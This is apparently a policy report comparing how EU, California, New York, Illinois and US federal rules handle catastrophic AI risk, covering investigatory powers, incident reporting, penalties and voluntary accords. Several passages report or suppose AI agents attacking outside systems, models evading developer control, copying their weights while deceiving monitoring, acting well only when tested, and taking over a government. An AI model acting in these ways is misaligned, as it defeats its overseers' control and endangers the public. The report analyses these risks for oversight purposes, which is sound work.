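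The AI Office also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI within the very large platforms and search engines that the EU's Digital Services Act covers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The July 2026 Omnibus added the responsibility for AI systems on platforms, which the original Act did not give the AI Office. The Omnibus did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models or change the wording of Articles 91 and 93, which contain two of the most important powers.

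### What the Commission can compel

The European Commission's powers start with Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets it demand the documents a company has prepared under the Act and any other information it needs to check compliance. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to make such a request on its behalf.

If the answers aren't enough, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test the model itself or have independent experts do it. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials may require access to the source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to everything the company's employees can see. They can also order the company to turn off any logging that would reveal what they were testing.

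Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request three kinds of measure from a company. The Commission can request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. It can request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also request that the company restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is necessary and appropriate.

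The first of these powers does not extend to Article 55, so the Commission can't use it to order better tests if a company's tests for loss of control are poor. It has to evaluate the model first, restrict the model, or seek a fine. It can also negotiate with the company and make its promises to reduce the risk legally binding.

An evaluation may take weeks, which is too slow if a model is already causing harm. The 2026 regulation therefore lets the Commission impose interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the law. This is probably the EU's fastest way to stop a release. A company might challenge this power in court, because the Act authorised the Commission to write procedural rules for evaluations and fines but did not mention interim bans.

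The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for companies that deliberately or negligently break the rules, withhold information, refuse access to a model or ignore a requested measure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to reply.

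A recall would work well against a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch off access, but not against one whose weights are already public. Article 93 does not explicitly allow the Commission to order a company to stop training a model, though officials could argue that a pause is a measure to reduce systemic risk.

### How the Commission has used its powers

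In August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the Act. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents AI companies before the EU.

According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, including security against human and AI threats, independent outside evaluation, and how companies monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set covered copyright and summaries of training data. It went to more than 30 companies that had not published such summaries or joined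 informal talks with the AI Office.

By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The article describes the replies as being about safety and security, but it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about catastrophic risks and how many only about copyright. A request for information does not mean the Commission suspects a company of breaking the law.

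The Commission's strongest power is to restrict, withdraw or recall models. After several incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems during tests, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that it could do this "in extreme cases", and that it was high time for developers to get their advanced models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

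As of 4 December 2026, the requests for information seem to be the only formal use of these powers against model developers. The Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a requested safety measure, a recall or a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects orders to fix problems to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He argues that having to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a business more than a fine.

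The shortage of formal action may partly reflect how the European Commission prefers to work. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. A company might fix a weak safeguard after a private conversation without the public ever hearing of it, so outsiders can't tell a successful dialogue from an unsuccessful one.

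### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

Critics doubt that the AI Office has enough specialists to check what developers tell it. If ten companies each had one leading model and updated its report every six months, the office would receive 20 reports a year. Each would cover at least four risks, so staff would have at least 80 risk assessments to examine, in addition to reading incident reports and running their own tests. The office would also need people who understand both virology and AI, and it would have to compete with developers to hire them.

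The Commission replies that it had the necessary "structures and competencies" in place before its enforcement powers began. It can appoint outside experts to evaluate models, and the Code requires companies to arrange independent tests. Both measures should reduce the AI Office's workload, but its officials still need enough expertise to recognise a bad evaluation. The first evaluation under Article 92 will be better evidence of the office's capacity than anything either side has offered so far.

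### Models used only inside a company

A more difficult criticism is that the Act excludes research and development before release, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains, and so can leave out models that developers keep for themselves. A model that escaped during months of internal use would be as dangerous as one that escaped after release.

Virkkunen answers that the rules cover the whole life cycle of a model. The law partly supports her. A developer can place a model on the market without selling it, by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. The exception for some purely internal uses does not apply to models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A company in Paris that used such a model in an internal coding tool might therefore have all the duties in Article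 55, even if it never sold the model.

A company in California could more easily avoid these obligations. The Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the EU, and a tool that engineers use only in San Francisco doesn't fit that definition. If the company has signed the Code, its safety framework must take into account the models it is developing and using, as well as those it sells. But it doesn't have to give the AI Office a model report until it places the model on the EU market.

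The AI Office might have to learn about such a model from the company's own staff. In August 2026 it opened an anonymous channel for people who work with developers of general-purpose models, and a separate one for businesses that build products on those models. Its public complaints tool does not accept complaints about developers' duties under Articles 53 to 55. An engineer who saw an unreleased model evade its controls could report this to the AI Office, but if the model had stayed in California, the Commission might have no clear power to order the company to act.

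## US state laws that define catastrophic risk by deaths and damage

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to tell the state about catastrophic risks from models that they use only internally, which EU law does not clearly require. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York and Illinois have since adopted almost the same definition. The numerical thresholds leave courts less to decide about what "catastrophic" means, but the law does not cover harms that fall outside the definition, even very large ones.

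### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

California's first attempt, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), used the term "critical harm". This meant any of the following, if a model caused or materially enabled it:

- the creation or use of a CBRN weapon, with mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, with mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage
- conduct by a model with limited human oversight that would be a serious crime if a person did it, with the same minimum harm
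- other grave harms to public safety and security of "comparable severity"

The bill did not define "mass casualties", so a court might have had to decide whether 20 deaths were enough. "Comparable severity" was just as vague, but it would have let the state act on a kind of disaster that legislators had not thought of.

SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model or deploying it internally if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also would have required yearly outside audits of developers' compliance and reports of safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. Companies that ran large computing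 clusters would have had to identify customers who might be training such a model.

The Attorney General could have asked a court to order a developer to stop. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of compute, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

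Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company deployed its model in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions".

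Newsom was right about smaller models, since a specialised biology model could be dangerous with far less compute. But that is a reason to extend the bill to such models, and a weak reason to leave the largest ones alone. His point about deployment resembles the one France, Germany and Italy made against the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and has the same weakness. Newsom did agree with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

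### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Although he had objected to the scope of SB 1047, SB 53 has the same compute threshold and still takes no account of where a company deploys its model. The bills differ mainly in what developers have to do.

SB 53 kept SB 1047's requirements for a written safety plan and incident reports, along with its whistleblower protections. It dropped the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, the mandatory audits, the checks on customers who buy computing power, and the proposed state Board of Frontier Models.

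SB 53 also dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. An earlier version would at least have made them disclose whether they could, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final list of required disclosures does not include this.

### The definition in detail

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to the required number of casualties or amount of damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

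- provides expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight, in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Deaths and serious injuries count together, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries would meet the threshold. Damage to intangible property counts, but a fall in a company's share price does not.

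The definition excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, so a model that repeats a chemistry textbook would not count. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which would include lawful military use, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

California made loss of control a separate legal category by listing evasion of control on its own in SB 53. Suppose a model evades its developer's control and accidentally causes an explosion that kills 60 people at a chemical plant. SB 1047 might have covered this only if the model's conduct amounted to a crime or a court accepted the harm as one of "comparable severity". SB 53 covers the risk of such an event without either condition. Because the definition concerns risk, a developer's duties begin before anyone is hurt.

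### Who has to comply

California's threshold of 10^26 operations includes the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Meta's Llama 3.1 used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. Meta would have had to train a model of that size on about 41 trillion tokens, instead of 15.6 trillion, to exceed California's threshold.

Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. This spares small companies much of the paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no revenue yet would not have to write a safety framework, even if it had trained the most capable model in the world. It would still have to publish a short report when it released the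 model and report serious incidents, but SB 53's civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers.

### What developers must publish and report

California requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its version of the safety framework required of signatories to the EU Code. The developer must describe how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The framework must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight.

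The law requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject. On a plain reading, a company could meet the requirement on outside evaluators by explaining that it seldom uses them.

A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains the redactions as far as it safely can.

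Large developers also send the state Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

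SB 53 also forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

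This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 1047 would have covered all employees, as well as many contractors and unpaid advisers. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed a model evading its controls would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is 3%.

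### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was initially stricter than SB 53. In *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman interprets the original text as barring developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. She said the original version would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

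The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, signed in March 2026, replaced the original text of the RAISE Act with one modelled on California's law. Its definition of catastrophic risk is the same as California's. The amendment also removed the ban on deployment and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

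New York still goes further than California in a few ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and they need the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will receive the reports, and large developers will fund the office. The office can also write regulations, which may include further reporting requirements, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

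The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, although WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers would have to register from November. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current registration. The required statement mainly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, though the requirement resembles a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is very little for a large AI company.

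Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is that developers with more than $500 million in revenue must have an annual audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that most of the act takes effect in January 2027 and the audits begin a year later. Before the bill became law, Tech Jacks Solutions wrote that incident reports would go to the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours.

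| | SB 1047, California (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of training compute | Over 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 | Close to SB 53; audits need revenue over $500 million |
| Harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, or comparable harm | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same as SB 53 | Close to SB 53 |
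| Body | Attorney General; Board of Frontier Models | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Emergency management agency (reportedly); Attorney General |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours (reportedly) |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
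| Start | None | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits January 2028 |

Two bills from California's 2025–26 legislative session address the reliability of AI auditors. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI models. Its original version would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over harm those models caused.

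Certification could be more demanding than an Illinois audit, because a certifier could judge the model against an outside standard instead of the company's own plan. A careless certifier could also do more harm than a careless auditor, because certification might make it harder for an injured person to win compensation. Legislators amended both bills after introducing them, so these details may have changed.

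### A $1.2 billion cyberattack

If an AI agent acting without meaningful human oversight broke into a payment company, destroyed its records and caused $1.2 billion in damage, the incident would meet SB 53's definition and the developer would have to report it. If $300 million of that loss were a fall in the company's share price, the definition would not apply, because SB 53 does not count such losses and the remaining $900 million is below its threshold.

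The definition probably doesn't apply if a criminal gang directed the attack and used the model only to write the code, because people would have supervised the attack and the model would not have evaded its user's control. This gap is odd because the damage would be the same, and deliberate misuse is the most familiar route to catastrophe. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave "precise instructions" for an attack on critical infrastructure, whether or not a person directed the attack.

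Even when an incident falls under SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, the law has no penalty for causing the damage. The Attorney General could seek a penalty if the developer failed to report the incident, misled the public about the risk or broke its own framework. A company harmed by the incident would have to sue under other laws.

### A near miss with no casualties

Under SB 53, the theft or escape of a model's weights, or a loss of control of a model, is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If the escaped model in the earlier London example had belonged to a San Francisco company, the company might not have had to report it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of the final amendments that legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

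The exception is that a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The company would therefore probably have to report the escape if the model had hidden the copying from its monitoring software, but would have no clear duty to do so if the model had just used an unprotected connection.

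SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of any escape of a model's weights that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The EU Code gives companies five days to report that a model has copied out its own weights. California might first learn of such an escape from the company's next summary on internal use, up to three months later, if the company assessed the risk and mentioned it. New York's office might be able to close this gap with a regulation on near misses.

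### Slow harm spread over many incidents

If AI agents defrauded 30,000 people of $50,000 each over a year, the losses would total $1.5 billion. Theft without human oversight is on SB 53's list of covered conduct, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk probably would not apply because each fraud looks like a separate incident. The Attorney General could argue that one agent running one scheme is a single incident. That argument would be much harder to make if thousands of agents, working for different people, had committed the frauds independently.

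The single-incident rule lets a developer plan for identifiable events and keeps a safety law for disasters from becoming a general law on fraud or accidents. However, the rule excludes harms that grow gradually, such as a slow loss of human influence. The EU's definition of systemic risk does not require a single incident.

### How the laws treat extinction

SB 53 and the RAISE Act put human extinction in the same category as much smaller catastrophes. A developer has the same duties and faces the same maximum penalty whether its model might kill 51 people or everyone. In its findings, the California Legislature named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible causes of catastrophe, but did not mention extinction.

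As with the EU's definition, defining catastrophic risk this way makes the laws easier to apply. But the requirement that a risk be "foreseeable and material" could lead companies to overlook very unlikely disasters. A 1 in 10 chance of killing 60 people has an expected toll of six deaths, while a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 8 billion has an expected toll of 80,000. A company might consider the first risk material and dismiss the second as too improbable, and neither statute has a rule for comparing them. Companies may set higher risk tiers for the worst outcomes in their frameworks, but the statutes don't require it.

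The thresholds also fit permanent disempowerment poorly. If AI systems took lasting control of a government without killing anyone, the takeover would count as catastrophic only if it caused more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A real takeover would probably meet that condition, but property loss would not be the main reason to call it a catastrophe.

### Evidence of compliance since January 2026

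There can be little public evidence yet on how well SB 53 is working, because incident reports and summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law. In 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing anonymised information about incidents, and the Attorney General will begin reporting on whistleblowers. The main duties under the New York and Illinois laws had not begun by 4 December 2026.

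Outsiders can check whether developers have published their frameworks and whether their reports on new models match those frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a US watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied this, and the dispute was partly about how to interpret the framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under the law.

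### Whether disclosure is enough

Critics object that these are disclosure laws, which cannot stop a dangerous model. SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services inspect a model or delay its release. The Attorney General might seek a court order under an older law, but SB 53 itself provides only for penalties. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

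Congress has been considering a federal replacement, the FRONTIER Act, but a revised version would override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Developers can also change their own rules. If a company's framework forbids the release of a model that can help with a biological attack, releasing one could lead to a penalty. But the company can weaken the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It seems the company could change the framework on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and explain the change at the end of the month.

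Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53, according to a California Legislature (2025) analysis. In the law's opening findings, the Legislature stated that major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information. It reasoned that compulsory reports would let officials learn about dangers in time to respond and let the public hold companies to what they publish. It also accepted that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care, and that it might need to pass further laws.

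There is also a political argument for this approach. SB 1047, which would have allowed a model to be stopped, never became law, and New York dropped its ban on deployment before the ban took effect. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states. Two large states have since copied much of it.

The sponsors' case is strongest for risks that develop over months, because legislators can use the reports to decide whether they need stronger powers. It is much weaker for a model that becomes dangerous on the day of its release, because a report 15 days later would help officials understand what had happened but could not prevent the harm.

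Illinois's audits should make the disclosures more reliable. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to securities law, which requires companies to tell investors the truth but leaves investors to decide which shares are worth buying. It sees the audits as a way to verify that developers keep the promises in their frameworks, a check that California and New York lack. An auditor could catch a company that skipped the tests for loss of control it had promised, but could also find a company fully compliant if it had promised only a few easy tests and carried them out.

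## US federal policy by executive order, testing agency and voluntary accord

In 2022 the US Congress defined existential risk in federal law, a term that neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 defines. But by 4 December 2026 Congress had not given any federal body a specific power to stop a developer from training or releasing a dangerous model. Presidents have instead used executive orders, a testing agency and a voluntary accord with six companies. They can set up such measures quickly, but they have limited authority over private companies, and a new president can undo the measures without a vote in Congress.

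### The 2022 Act and RAND's assessment

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed as part of a defence bill in December 2022, defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". If AI systems permanently took control but left people alive, the event would be catastrophic but not existential under these definitions. An incident that killed 51 people would be neither, although it would exceed California's threshold.

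The Act's examples of such threats include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment with more than a dozen other departments and agencies. They had to report to Congress within a year and must report again every ten years.

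The Department of Homeland Security gave the work to RAND, a research organisation. RAND (2024) assessed the risks over the next 30 years from six sources, including AI. It concluded that overall global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the following decade. RAND treated AI largely as an amplifier of other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, but also considered whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure and disempower people.

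The Act places duties on officials and none on AI developers. It also requires officials to plan for the welfare of civilians after a catastrophe, which would help after a pandemic but not after human extinction. Reports are due every ten years, the next around the end of 2033. That interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes but much too slow for AI, whose progress UK testers measure in months.

### Executive Order 14110 and its reporting rule

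President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, created the first federal reporting duty for developers of the largest models. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could be very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

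- making it much easier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting weaknesses automatically
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

The third example is a form of loss of control, which the order named almost two years before California's SB 53 did. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to prevent dangerous uses.

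Until the Commerce Department wrote a more technical definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold California later used. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. This covered some of the small, specialised models that Governor Newsom worried about a year later.

Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about any training they were doing or planning, how they protected the model's weights, and what they had found when they tried to make the model misbehave, including the results of any tests for self-replication. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report them. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industries that matter to national defence. Critics thought this stretched a law meant for military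 supply.

The order set reporting requirements similar to those UK ministers suggested in 2023 but never introduced. If the escaped model in the earlier examples had belonged to a San Francisco company in 2024, federal officials might have known that the company was training it and how it had done in self-replication tests. But the order did not clearly require the company to report the escape, and it gave officials no power to stop the company from testing similar models.

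The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but did not finalize it. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. His administration argued that the order's requirements burdened companies and threatened American leadership in AI. Congress had never written the reporting duty into statute, so Trump could end it without congressional approval.

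### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration had also set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 the Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Like the UK's institute, it could advise developers but not give them orders.

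In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and that the new standards would not limit innovators. CAISI was to concentrate on what the department called demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign models for hidden weaknesses.

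The AI Action Plan, which the White House published the following month, treats extreme risk mainly as a matter of national security. It warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and weapons development, and gives CAISI the lead in testing for them. The plan also calls for research into how models work and how to control them, because unpredictable systems are difficult to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. That research could also help prevent loss of control, but the plan presents it as a problem of reliability. This framing is likely to lead to tests of whether a targeting system, for example, will work when needed, rather than tests of whether a model is behaving well only because it has detected the test.

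CAISI kept the testing agreements. By June 2026 it was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Early that month Trump signed another executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Broadband Breakfast described it as a scaled-back measure that retreated from stricter oversight.

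The government did not publish the framework for these reviews. Fortune (2026) relays reports that officials would have 30 days to examine a model in a high-security environment, and that the developer's employees would have limited access to it during that time. If so, a voluntary American review might restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which EU law does not clearly do. But a company could avoid this restriction by not submitting its model. Developers that publish their models' weights were unsure whether they could take part, and some worried that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models.

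### Preemption without a statute

The Trump administration has put more legal effort into stopping state AI laws than into regulating developers. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, normally requires Congress to act. Congress refused in 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. It required the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws also lost access to some federal broadband money. The order can compel federal lawyers to sue and federal officials to withhold grants, but it cannot cancel a state's law. The lawyers have to persuade a court to do that, and there is no federal statute on frontier models to support their case.

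In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress create a "minimally burdensome national standard". The recommendations have no legal force. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some conflicting state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued at each step that the administration cannot override state AI laws without Congress. He seems to be right about the executive order, since a president cannot repeal a state law. The FTC's theory is easier to defend, because federal regulations can sometimes override state law, but no court had accepted it by the end of November.

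Political pressure has been more effective. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill would have required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, with the same compute threshold as SB 53. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

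### The accord of 29 September

In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked outside systems in several incidents, which increased the pressure for federal rules. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. According to the Australian policy institute ASPI (2026), Trump rejected new federal rules and called the agreement "morally binding".

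The signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed on a timetable. By the end of 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and the companies are to announce a process for checking, among other things, that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They committed to minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

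The auditors should therefore start work a year before Illinois requires them, which is an advantage of a voluntary agreement. However, the government cannot fine a company for missing a date or make it act on an auditor's findings. The FTC might be able to penalise a company that falsely told the public it was following the accord, because that could be a deceptive business practice. A company could avoid that penalty by admitting that it had stopped following the accord.

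### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, a few days after ordering the executive branch to call AI "super intelligence". This makes federal documents harder to read, because the government now uses the term for ordinary chatbots, while most researchers reserve it for systems far beyond human ability. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, and its members include Vice President JD Vance. Its recommendations to the president are due within 120 days, by around the start of February 2027.

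At its first meeting, the force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). One question in the force's reported charter is whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. Another is what harm too much regulation could do, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

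The task force has already told developers that they "must immediately disclose" incidents, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), but its announcement cannot create a legal duty. The following week, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training. Clayton told an interviewer that Americans want to know that "the government is the cop on the beat", and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. The task force is still considering whether to make reporting mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

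Companies still have some reason to cooperate, because the federal government is a large customer and can investigate them under other laws. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the force lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. Her objection is fair, given how quickly Executive Order 14110 was revoked.

### The administration's case against new rules

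Trump's main argument is that regulation would ruin an industry the country needs. On 14 September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Vance made a related argument in Paris in February 2025, saying that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

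The administration also argues that the United States is racing China, so any delay would let a rival develop the most powerful systems first. It says fifty different sets of state rules would be especially hard for start-ups to follow. In an interview with Time, Trump pointed to the Justice Department and the FBI as existing safeguards. Clayton takes a more moderate position. He wants candid talks that keep the government informed while "not holding people back", and cites how financial regulators work with banks to manage risk.

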